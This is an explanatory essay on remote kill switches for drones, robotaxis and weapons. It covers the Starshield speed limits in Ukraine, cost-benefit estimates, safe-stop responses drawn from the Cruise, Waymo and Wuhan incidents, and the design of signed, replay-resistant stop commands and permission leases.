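A service that drones depend on can change quickly, as Ukraine found in October 2026. Its medium-range strike drones and newest interceptors rely on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. On the night of 13 October, Starshield began disconnecting anything moving faster than about 100 mph, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The strike drones normally flew at about twice that speed.

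Full service resumed after ten days, but the limit returned in November. By the end of that month it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where it led to heavy drone losses and cancelled missions, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

Nobody has accepted responsibility. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, ordered the first limit. Musk says Washington controls Starshield, while the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, says the decision is Musk's. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX told Ukraine any problem was technical. That explanation is hard to believe, because the problem starts at a particular speed and affects only one side of the front line.

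The limit affected missions that needed speed much as a remote stop would have, though slower drones kept flying. It also damaged trust well beyond Ukraine. The New York Sun's *Fearing American 'Kill Switches,' European Militaries Are Buying Local* reports that this fear is turning European allies away from American arms.

### Comparing the expected losses

One of Schneier's readers argued that nobody can judge a kill switch in the abstract, only by weighing the costs and benefits of a particular design. An operator can do this with a simple comparison. A remote stop is worth having if

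h × s × A > m × M + running cost

where

- h is the chance of a hijack in a year
- s is the chance that the stop works in time
- A is the loss it averts when it works
- m is the chance in a year that someone misuses the stop or that it triggers falsely
- M is the loss when that happens.

The left side is the average yearly benefit, and m × M is the average yearly harm. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

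| | Each order can stop the whole fleet | Each order can stop 5% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a hijack (h) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance the stop works in time (s) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss averted (A) | $500 million | $500 million |
| **Expected yearly benefit** | **$400,000** | **$150,000** |
| Yearly chance of misuse or false trigger (m) | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from misuse or false trigger (M) | $50 million | $2.5 million |
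| **Expected yearly harm** | **$500,000** | **$25,000** |

If one order can stop the whole fleet, the stop does more harm than good even if it costs nothing to run. Limiting each order to 5% of the fleet cuts the harm by 95%. The limit also makes the stop less useful against someone who has hijacked many cars, so s falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in the example. The benefit still exceeds the harm by $125,000 a year, so the stop is worth having if it costs less than that.

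Limiting each order to 5% of the cars works only if the system also enforces a delay or a fresh approval between orders. Otherwise, someone could stop the whole fleet by sending twenty orders in a row, each for a different 5%. The example also assumes that the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of cars stopped. An attacker who could choose the cars might pick those on a bridge or outside a hospital, and do far more than 5% of the damage that stopping the whole fleet would cause.

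Operators should estimate s separately for each kind of hijack. A stop order from the back-end servers might work well against a thief who has broken into one car, but an intruder who controls the servers could block it. That intruder is also the most able to seize the whole fleet, so s may be lowest where A is highest.

M should include other people's losses, such as those of a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind stopped cars. A company that counts only its own lost fares and towing bills will underestimate the harm.

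### Why the figures are uncertain

We can infer little about h from the lack of any publicly known criminal takeover of a driverless fleet. If an event has not happened in n years of observation, a common statistical rule puts its highest plausible yearly chance at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the world's driverless fleets had operated for a combined 50 years without a hijack, h could still be as high as 6%, sixty times the figure in the example. It would take about 3,000 fleet-years without a hijack to show that h was below 0.1%, and by then the attackers and their tools would have changed.

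m is also hard to estimate, because many false triggers and misuses probably go unreported. An operator can partly deal with this uncertainty by calculating how wrong its guesses would have to be to change the decision. When one order can stop the whole fleet, benefit and harm are equal if h is 0.125%, or one hijack in 800 years instead of the assumed one in 1,000. Nobody can estimate h precisely enough to distinguish those rates, so the comparison can't settle whether to use that design.

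With the 5% limit, h could be as low as a sixth of its assumed value, or m as high as six times its assumed value, before the stop's harm matched its benefit. Running costs reduce this margin. If they were $100,000 a year, the stop would not be worth having if h fell below about 0.083%.

An average also doesn't show whether losses come one at a time or all together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 2,000 has a 1% chance of being wrongly stopped in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, such as faulty receivers in individual cars, about 20 cars stop over the year and a tow truck can collect them one at a time. If the cause is a stolen key that works on every car, all 2,000 stop together in one year out of 100, and none stop in the other 99. The average is 20 cars a year in both cases, but only the simultaneous stop could block a city or bankrupt the operator.

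The cars in a fleet usually share servers and software, and sometimes keys, so their failures are likely to be correlated. Ukraine's drones shared a satellite service, so a single speed limit affected many of them at once. Operators should therefore decide how large a loss they and the city could withstand, and reject any design that could exceed it, even if its average loss looks low.

### Alternatives to a remote stop

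An operator may also be able to reduce the same losses by removing a connection, which lowers the chances of both hijacking and misuse. A drone that photographs power lines can store its pictures on a memory card, so it doesn't need the internet in flight. Singapore's Yutong buses receive their updates by cable for a similar reason. The drawbacks are slower security repairs and the loss of remote diagnostics. A robotaxi needs a connection for bookings and remote assistance, but its maker can still leave out the most dangerous functions, as Aurora did with remote driving.

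Limits built into the vehicle need no outside command, so nobody can use them to halt a fleet. A speed limit is especially valuable because collision energy grows with the square of the speed, so a shuttle limited to 25 km/h carries a quarter of the energy it would have at 50 km/h. The limit should be in separate hardware, such as the motor controller, where an intruder in the driving software can't raise it. Even then, a hijacker could drive the shuttle into a crowd at 25 km/h. A geofence can keep a vehicle away from crowded places, but false satellite signals may defeat it. For weapons, Zittrain noted that batteries that run down and are hard to replace already act as a limit, as does the need for maintenance that an enemy can't carry out.

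Local physical control avoids the risk of a fleet-wide stop. WeLiveSecurity recommends that privately and commercially owned self-driving vehicles keep controls that let a person override the software, and that robotaxis have an emergency brake for passengers. Using either would automatically alert the operator and the emergency services. A switch on the outside would also work on an empty car, but robbers could use it as easily as the police. Armies have a cruder form of local control. They destroy equipment before the enemy captures it, but this fails if the soldiers flee first, as they did at Mosul.

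These measures change how much a remote stop can add, so an operator should repeat the comparison after choosing among them. If a speed limit reduced A in the example from $500 million to $100 million, the stop with the 5% limit would provide $30,000 of benefit a year and cause $25,000 of harm, so almost any running cost would make it a bad purchase.

### Which vehicles have the strongest case

The case for a remote stop is strongest when vehicles are heavy and fast, have no driver, operate among the public and need a permanent connection anyway, as driverless trucks and robotaxis do. A hijacker could kill many people with one, there may be nobody aboard to brake, and the stop can use the existing connection. The operator should still limit how many vehicles each stop command can reach.

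Immobilisers for hired vans are also easy to justify, because theft is common enough for a large hire company to know its own rate. Suppose 2% of its vans are stolen each year, each theft costs $30,000 and an immobiliser prevents half the loss. The benefit is $300 per van per year. If the immobiliser wrongly stops 1% of vans from starting each year, and each failure costs $200, the harm is $2 per van. These figures are invented too, but the benefit would still exceed the harm if they were far off, provided that one stolen key can't immobilise every van.

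For large drones, the answer depends more on where they fly. Stopping one over a city may drop it on someone, which offsets some of the harm the stop prevents, but a stop over the sea or empty land does little damage. Armed drones and other advanced weapons can do enormous harm if captured, but a false stop in battle could also be disastrous. The buyer of such a weapon has good reason to want its own stop switch and equally good reason to refuse one that the seller controls.

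The case for a remote stop is weakest for small drones that stay within the pilot's sight, delivery robots that move at walking pace, and buses with a driver. The drones and robots can do little damage, and a bus driver can usually brake. If such a vehicle has no internet connection, adding one just for a remote stop would probably create more risk than the stop could remove.

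## Choosing what the vehicle does when it is told to stop

An operator that wants to stop a vehicle remotely has to specify what the vehicle does when it receives the order. Switching everything off is seldom safe. A four-rotor drone without power falls, and a car that loses its motor at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) keeps rolling. If air and tyre resistance slow the car by 0.5 m/s², it takes a minute to stop and covers 900 metres. If the driving computer has also lost power, nothing is steering the car during that time.

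The order should instead bring the vehicle to a safe state. Regulators call this a minimal risk condition, which is a little misleading because a car could qualify while blocking a fire engine. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the engineering body SAE defines the term only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

### Braking gently or hard

Under constant braking, a vehicle's stopping time is its speed divided by its deceleration, and its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration.

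| Starting speed | Gentle braking (2 m/s²) | Hard braking (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 s, 225 m | 5 s, 75 m |
| 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 7 s, 48 m | 2.3 s, 16 m |

The distances are measured from when the brakes engage. At 30 m/s, each second the order takes to arrive adds 30 metres.

Hard braking endangers whoever is behind. Suppose the following driver is travelling at the same 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and can also brake at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s², the driver needs a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 2 m/s², 4 metres is enough. Gentle braking is therefore the better default, but when a hijacker is driving towards people, shortening the stopping distance by 150 metres is worth the risk of a rear-end collision.

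### Four responses for a car

Stopping in lane is the quickest response and relies on the fewest systems. The ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements for two versions. A straight stop needs only the brakes, while an in-lane stop also needs steering and a way to detect the lane.

On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, a car that brakes hard in a straight line ends up nearly 6 metres from the middle of its lane, while one that brakes gently ends up about 48 metres away, far off the road. If a car's steering can't be trusted, it should therefore brake hard on a bend, even though gentle braking is usually safer.

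Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but almost all of the car's systems must be working for it to do so. It also takes longer, which gives a hijacker more time.

Finishing the trip at low speed suits a working car that has lost its connection, or one that its operator wants off the road as a precaution. The last 4 kilometres take eight minutes at 30 km/h, and the passengers still reach their destination. Continuing slowly is a poor choice on a motorway, where a slow car is a hazard, and it is useless against someone who has taken over the driving software.

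Preventing a restart is the gentlest of the four options, so an operator that can wait until the car stops should prefer it. The immobiliser should leave the doors, lights and heating working, since someone may still be inside.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Pulling over can badly injure someone, as it did in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath.

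About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, but she survived. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her legs, which its software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The software had misclassified the accident as a side impact. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's position wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

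Remote staff could not have prevented this. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over and stopped less than four seconds later. Yet a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, so a person who checked the cameras before the car moved would probably have seen her. Koopman concludes that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, despite public pressure to keep roads clear. He suspects that criticism of earlier stoppages had encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly, which is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence.

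Cruise, which has since closed, recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company said the corrected version would have kept the car still, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

A remote order to pull over could cause the same injury. After any impact, a car should stay where it is and reject pull-over orders until someone has confirmed from the camera images that nobody is under or against it. The car itself has to enforce this wait, because remote staff may connect too late. The wait blocks a lane for some minutes, but rescuers sometimes want the car to stay there anyway. The emergency crews who reached the woman eight minutes after the impact asked Cruise's staff to keep the car in place.

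### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

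A backlog like this builds up quickly. If 1,000 cars asked Waymo's roughly 70 agents for help at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait about 14 minutes.

Estimates of how many cars stalled vary widely. Local News Matters wrote that more than 1,500 became inoperable, while The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) mentions dozens. The two outlets may be counting different things, since "stalled" could describe both a car that paused for two minutes and one that blocked a junction for an hour. Waymo told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing to the same regulator, San Francisco listed three times robotaxis directly affected the fire service's response, but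 said its records were incomplete.

The city also struggled to reach the company. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, because each car was taking a sensible precaution and the problem was that they all relied on the same small group of people.

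Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. This is a useful model for an ordered fleet-wide stop, though the account comes from the company. Even a staged recall can get stuck. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the operator may have to free particular cars first.

Waymo has since added a way to tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without sending a request first, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue of requests. It also creates another message that can change the behaviour of every car at once, so that message needs the same protection as a stop order.

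### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the police about robotaxis that had stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, which had more than 1,000 in the city. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

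Some of the robotaxis stopped on elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. A driver approaching at 80 km/h with a 1.5-second reaction time needs about 75 metres to stop behind a stationary car, even when braking hard. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis, although the police reported no injuries.

The doors opened, but several passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic. One man's car stopped on the Third Ring Road and stayed there for nearly two hours before it drove itself to the shoulder, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026). He said the in-car emergency button was useless. Another passenger reached an agent within about 15 seconds, learned there was a network fault and got out. A working voice line makes a great difference to passengers, but the operator must have enough staff to answer it when every car stops at once.

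The cause is still not publicly established, and nobody has published evidence of an attack. The police gave only a preliminary finding of system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and the back-end servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, but it names no source. A lost connection fits what passengers described, including the agents' references to a network problem. But Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

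If the connection was the cause, the cars' lost-link behaviour was a bad choice for a ring road. Their cameras, steering and brakes were presumably still working, and at least one car was later able to reach the shoulder. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over.

### China's response

The Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new test projects or expand to new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's service in Wuhan closed, but existing services elsewhere continued. The authorities gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).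 By early August, passengers could again call Baidu's Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

One company's outage therefore held back its competitors for about three months. An operator estimating the cost of a mistaken fleet-wide stop should include the possibility that regulators will suspend its service, as they did in Wuhan for about four months.

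New rules deal more directly with the weakness that Wuhan seemed to expose. China's first mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems, published on 30 July, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to CCTV News (2026), it specifies when and how a car must carry out its minimal risk strategy. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the June draft required highly automated cars to manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself, and gave models already approved until August 2028 to comply. According to ifeng, the draft also requires a car with an unstable connection to find a reasonable response using its own systems.

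Work on these rules had begun before the outage. A February draft for cars that need a human driver on standby already called for the car to move out of traffic if the driver failed to take over, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

Since 30 October, Shanghai has required companies testing or demonstrating driverless cars there to send someone to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. That is realistic for one car but would be very hard if a hundred stopped at once.

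### Ordering a whole fleet to stop

No evidence has emerged that anyone ordered the Wuhan cars to stop, but an order that made every car brake in its lane would block the streets in the same way. If 1,000 cars stalled and the operator had 50 crews, each moving two cars an hour, clearing the streets would take ten hours, during which fire engines would have to find ways around the stalled cars.

An operator should therefore avoid having a single fleet-wide command that means "stop now". A staged order does less damage:

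1. Cars accept no new passengers, and parked cars stay parked.
2. Cars with passengers finish the trip, or set them down at the nearest safe place.
3. Empty cars leave the main roads and park in small groups, at different times and in different streets.
4. The operator orders individual cars to stop in lane if they do not comply or if it believes that someone has hijacked them.

The first three steps work only if the driving software is sound. If an intruder has corrupted it across the fleet and is driving cars at people, braking every car in its lane is the right order, because blocked roads do less harm than the attack. The operator therefore also needs this harsher command, with stricter conditions on its use.

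A lost connection should not have the same effect as that harsher command, because an attacker could then cause that effect just by knocking out the servers. A car that loses contact should keep driving on its own systems until it reaches somewhere it can park.

Events in San Francisco also showed that a company that orders its cars to stop must be able to remove them. City officials and Waymo agreed at a hearing that they had relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. An operator should work out in advance how many cars its own staff can recover in an hour, and limit the number stopped in one wave accordingly.

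### Bringing a drone down

Since a drone has to come down eventually, the choice is about where it lands and how hard.

Hovering gives the pilot time to think, but it requires a reliable way to hold position and drains the battery. If a drone with ten minutes of charge left hovers for eight, it can no longer reach most of the places where it could have landed.

Landing is usually the best response for a four-rotor drone whose motors still work. Descending from 120 metres at 3 m/s takes 40 seconds, which gives people below some chance to move away. Landing is a bad choice over a motorway or a lake, so the drone should first fly to better ground if it can determine its position.

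Cutting the motors is the fastest response and the most violent. A drone at 120 metres falls for √(2 × 120 ÷ 9.81), or about 5 seconds. If it was flying at 15 m/s, it travels about 74 metres forward as it falls and hits the ground at about 51 m/s. These figures ignore air resistance, which would slow the fall and shorten the forward distance. Even so, an operator who wants the drone to land in an empty field has to cut the motors before it reaches the field.

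Under a parachute that falls at 5 m/s, the same descent takes 24 seconds. In an 8 m/s wind, the drone drifts 192 metres and lands at about 9 m/s, with roughly a thirtieth of the energy of the free fall. The landing is much softer, but the drone could come down anywhere in a much larger area, depending on the wind. If the parachute takes two seconds to open, the drone falls about 20 metres first, so the parachute may not help at lower heights.

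How much this matters depends on how many people are below. The number of people a falling drone is likely to hit is roughly the density of people multiplied by the area it strikes. If it strikes 5 square metres in a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the chance of hitting someone is about 1 in 100, and lower still if most people are indoors. In a crowd with one person per square metre, it would hit about five. Cutting the motors may therefore be reasonable over farmland but indefensible over a stadium. If a heavy drone is heading for the stadium, the operator should bring it down before it arrives.

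Winged drones need different treatment because they can glide with the motor off. One that glides 10 metres forward for every metre of height it loses could travel 1.2 kilometres from a height of 120 metres. To end the flight quickly, the termination system has to release a parachute or set the control surfaces so that the aircraft spirals down.

### Why returning home fails under spoofing

Drones are commonly set to fly back to their launch point when they lose their link, because this usually saves the aircraft. A spoofed drone, however, flies until its false position matches the stored position of home. If the false position is 500 metres east of the real one, the drone lands 500 metres west of home, perhaps on a road, but records a landing at home. An attacker who keeps changing the offset can keep the drone flying or try to steer it to a landing place. Iran claimed to have captured the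 American RQ-170 this way, but the claim remains disputed.

A remote stop that orders the drone home could therefore deliver it to the hijacker. If the operator suspects spoofing, the drone should ignore its satellite position, use its downward camera to hover in place, and land there. It should measure height with a rangefinder or barometer and exclude satellite data, which the Hornet Mini at White Sands failed to do. If the drone has no camera, or is flying over water at night, it will drift somewhat as it lands, and a parachute may be the better choice.

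### Matching the response to the situation

The operator should pick the least disruptive response that will end the danger in time and that relies only on systems it still trusts. It should make these choices before an emergency and store them in the vehicle. If it can't tell whether a system is sound, it should use a response from the table that doesn't need that system. The speeds are starting points that the operator should adjust for its vehicles and roads.

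| Vehicle and speed | People at risk | Systems still trusted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, parked | Anyone inside | Immobiliser | Refuse to restart; keep doors, lights and heating working |
| Car, any speed, just after an impact | Someone under or against the car | Brakes | Stay still until a person has checked the cameras |
| Car, up to 50 km/h, connection lost | Passengers; road users behind | All driving systems | Finish the trip at low speed or park at the next safe place |
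| Car, up to 50 km/h, operator orders a stop | Passengers; cyclists beside the car | All driving systems | Pull over, then refuse to restart |
| Car, about 108 km/h, operator orders a stop | Passengers; drivers behind | All driving systems | Leave at the next exit or stop on the shoulder, braking at about 2 m/s² |
| Car, any speed, hijacked | Mainly drivers behind | Brakes, steering and lane detection, but not the main driving computer | Stop in lane at about 2 m/s² with hazard lights on |
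| Car, any speed, hijacked | People in its path, or a bend ahead | Brakes only | Stop in a straight line at about 6 m/s² |
| Four-rotor drone, any speed | Few people below | Motors, flight computer and satellite position | Return home or land at a chosen site |
| Four-rotor drone, any speed, spoofing suspected | Few people below | Motors, flight computer, camera and height sensor | Hover briefly, then land on the spot |
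| Drone, any speed, at 50 m or higher | People scattered below | Separate parachute system only | Stop the motors and release the parachute, allowing for wind |
| Four-rotor drone, about 15 m/s | Nobody below, but a crowd ahead | Separate motor cut-off only | Cut the motors at least 75 m before the crowd from a height of 120 m |
| Winged drone, any speed | Nobody below, but a crowd ahead | Separate termination system only | Release the parachute or force a steep spiral, and do not rely on motor cut alone |

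## Building a stop command that works and cannot be forged

After an operator has chosen how each vehicle should stop, it needs a reliable way to send the order. A hijacker may control the vehicle's main computer or jam its radio, and someone else may try to forge a stop order to a vehicle that is working normally. An engineer would start with hardware that can stop the vehicle without using the main computer, then decide which orders that hardware should accept.

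### Hardware that works without the main computer

To work even when an intruder has broken into the main computer, the stop mechanism needs its own receiver, its own power and its own connection to the motors or brakes.

The US Army Research Laboratory built a simple wireless kill switch for tests that fly several drones at once. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a small unit on each drone with its own radio, battery and microcontroller (a small computer that does one job). When the unit receives a stop order, it opens a relay, an electronic switch, and cuts power to the flight controller that keeps the drone stable. The drone then crashes, which the laboratory preferred to letting it fly out of the test area. One person on the ground can disable any of eight drones individually, or all of them with a single switch.

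In ground tests the relay responded within a fraction of a second, and the radio link worked at up to 664 metres. But when the team tried the unit on a real drone held on the ground, the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds because the motors' speed controllers had a separate power supply. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 37 metres in that time. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, concludes from the locks on nuclear weapons that a lock should block the one path that every use must take. On a drone, that path is the power to the motors.

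The ground station's confirmation light came on when the relay opened, so it could show a drone as disabled while its rotors were still turning. Confirmation should instead come from a sensor that measures whether the vehicle has stopped, such as a rotor or wheel speed sensor. The lights also lagged when all eight units replied at once, because the radios missed some of the replies. A thousand cars replying at once could cause the same problem, so each should wait a slightly different time before replying.

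A car has to brake to stop, so its stop unit should have its own wire to the brake controller. Operators such as Ruter are trying to isolate their vehicles' outside connections, and the stop unit adds another, so it should accept only the few messages needed to stop and restart the vehicle.

Military test ranges have for decades fitted missiles and drones with flight termination receivers, which end the flight when a range safety officer sends the order. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American ranges use, requires the system to have its own power source and to keep working when any other part of the vehicle fails. No single fault may disable it. On a remotely piloted drone with an autopilot, the ordinary control link must not be able to override the termination receiver. The standard also bans hidden software features and requires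 an independent check of the code.

The system must be at least 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. Proving that by trials alone would take about 3,000 successful stops in a row, so the standard relies on design rules and component tests instead. Fitting two receivers, either of which can stop the vehicle, can improve reliability. If each fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. However, false stops roughly double, because either receiver can cause one.

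Research vehicles use cheaper hardware. *OpenPodcar2*, by Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026), is a mobility scooter converted to drive itself at up to 15 km/h. The experimenter holds a wired trigger. Releasing it cuts power to the drive motor through a relay, whatever the software is doing, and the loss of current engages the motor's brake. This design works well at 15 km/h but would be dangerous on a motorway.

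*NeoRacer* (Bandyopadhyay, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a small racing car with a separate microcontroller that stops the car if the main computer stops sending commands. This protects against a software crash but not a hijack, since an intruder would keep sending commands. The car's radio switch is a better defence because it makes the microcontroller ignore the main computer and obey a person with a handset. This works only if the main computer can't rewrite the microcontroller's software, which a buyer should check in any similar design.

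### Checking who sent the order

The Army team limited each message to a single byte to keep the radios from crashing. A byte has only 256 possible values, too few to include proof of who sent the message, so the radios themselves would have to verify the sender. That may be acceptable on a closed range, but a fleet on public roads needs a digital signature on every command.

The operator computes a digital signature from the order and a private key, and the vehicle checks it with a mathematically linked public key. If anyone changes even one character of the order, the check fails. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, and a small processor can usually check it in well under a tenth of a second.

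The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so a thief who takes a vehicle apart finds nothing that would help them forge an order. KARR's anti-theft devices lacked this protection because they all shared one secret key. Bellovin finds the same principle in nuclear locks, which don't contain the secret needed to arm the weapon.

A signature proves who wrote an order but not when, or for which vehicle. The signed order should therefore include:

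- the address of one particular vehicle
- the action, such as "pull over"
- an order number higher than any the vehicle has accepted before
- an expiry time.

Suppose that at 14:00 on Monday the operator orders a car to pull over. An attacker records the message and sends an exact copy on Wednesday, when the car is back in service.

| Check in the car's stop unit | Genuine order on Monday | Copy sent on Wednesday |
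|---|---|---|
| Does the signature match the public key? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the order addressed to this car? | Yes | Yes |
| Is its number higher than the last one accepted? | Yes, 41 is higher than 40 | No, the car has already accepted 41 |
| Is it still in date? | Yes, it expires at 14:01 | No, it expired on Monday |
| **Result** | The car stores the number 41, pulls over and confirms that it is stationary | The car keeps driving and reports the attempt |

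The order needs both the number and the expiry time because each catches copies that the other misses. If the attacker had jammed the car on Monday while recording the order, the car would never have received number 41, and only the expiry time would reveal the copy. Without the number, the car would accept any copy sent within the first minute. The car must also store the last number in memory that survives a power cut, or disconnecting the battery could reset that number to zero.

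A false satellite time could make genuine orders look out of date, so the stop unit should keep its own clock and refuse large corrections. Alternatively, the car can send the operator a fresh random number to include in the signed order. If a message takes 150 milliseconds each way, this exchange adds 300 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 9 metres.

The private key should be in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs orders without releasing the key. An intruder on the back-end servers then can't copy the key but could still send the module orders to sign, so the module needs its own rules about what it will sign. The public key in the vehicle isn't secret, but it must be in memory that nobody can overwrite remotely, because an attacker who replaced it with their own could sign orders the vehicle would accept.

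### How test ranges protect their orders

Test ranges use a secret key that the transmitter and receiver share. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I–IV Reports* (2002) proposed encrypting each command as a 64-bit block. Forty of those bits identify the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and the receiver checks them after decryption. A random forgery would pass about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. A receiver that accepts the codes of eight ranges is eight times as likely to accept a forgery, which is a reason to give each vehicle as few valid codes as possible.

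The encryption is meant to keep out forged orders. Secrecy hardly matters because, in the study's words, "an exploding missile is not a subtle event". Each order also carries a counter. In the study's worked example, an attacker replays an old "arm" order numbered 2, and the receiver ignores it because its count has already reached 3.

The ranges repeat the current order continuously, so their receivers accept a number equal to or higher than the last one. A copy of the latest order therefore passes the check. Accepting the copy is harmless if repeating the order changes nothing, as with "stop", but the rule would be bad for "restart".

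Honeywell Aerospace sells a receiver of this type, the *EFTR80-1 Enhanced Flight Termination Receiver*, for missiles, space launchers and drones. It decrypts orders with Triple DES, the encryption method in the 2002 study. A new design should at least use AES, a newer standard that was already described in the study as very well suited to the task. The shared key is a bigger drawback for a fleet. According to the study, receivers containing a current key must stay in a controlled place. That is practical for a missile on a military base but impossible for a robotaxi parked in the street.

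Securing an order can also delay it. At Cape Canaveral, the study recorded 262 milliseconds for an unprotected order to take effect, 1,060 for a protected order to an uncrewed vehicle and 2,033 for one to a crewed vehicle. A car at 30 m/s would travel about 24 metres in the 798 milliseconds between the first two figures. Those were older systems, and according to the 2025 standard, most ranges accept a maximum of 250 milliseconds from order to action.

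### When no signal arrives

None of these checks helps if the stop command never reaches the vehicle, so the designer also has to decide what the vehicle should do when it receives no signal. The Army unit stops a drone only when ordered to. Its relay normally stays closed, so the drone keeps flying if the unit's battery runs flat or a link in the unit breaks. A radio fault therefore can't crash a working drone, but a hijacker can keep a stolen one flying by jamming the link.

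*OpenPodcar2* stops unless the experimenter keeps holding the trigger. Jamming can't keep such a vehicle moving, but if the trigger's signal is sent by radio, anyone with a jammer can stop the vehicle.

Termination receivers can work either way. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Flight Termination Receiver* describes a model that lets the user set how long the signal may be missing before the receiver acts. A test range can accept some false stops because it keeps people out of the area below, but the 2025 standard still allows a design that ends the flight only when the drone has lost both its ordinary control link and its termination link. With that design, a single radio fault can't bring the drone down, though an attacker who jams both links still can.

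A fleet on public roads can combine stop orders with permissions to drive that expire after some minutes or hours. A stop order acts within seconds when the link works, and the expiry limits how long a hijacker can keep a vehicle running by jamming the link.

### Permission leases and the locks on nuclear weapons

A permission lease works in four steps:

1. The operator's server signs a permission that names one vehicle and a duration, such as 15 minutes.
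2. The vehicle's stop unit checks the signature and starts a timer.
3. Every minute the vehicle requests a new lease, which restarts the timer.
4. If the operator suspects a hijacking, it stops renewing. When the timer runs out, the stop unit begins the planned response, such as parking at the next safe place.

The timer has to be in the stop unit, since a hijacked main computer could ignore it. If the hijacker controls the driving software, the stop unit also needs a response that doesn't depend on that software, such as braking in the lane. Each lease needs a number or a fresh random value, or a thief could keep a vehicle running by replaying an old lease.

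The lease descends from the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. In the 1950s the United States stored nuclear weapons in several allied countries and worried about who might use them. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. According to Bellovin, the armed forces strongly opposed them, partly because they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. The generals accepted the locks when they saw that they could keep locked weapons near the front line with less risk that the Soviet Union would capture and use them.

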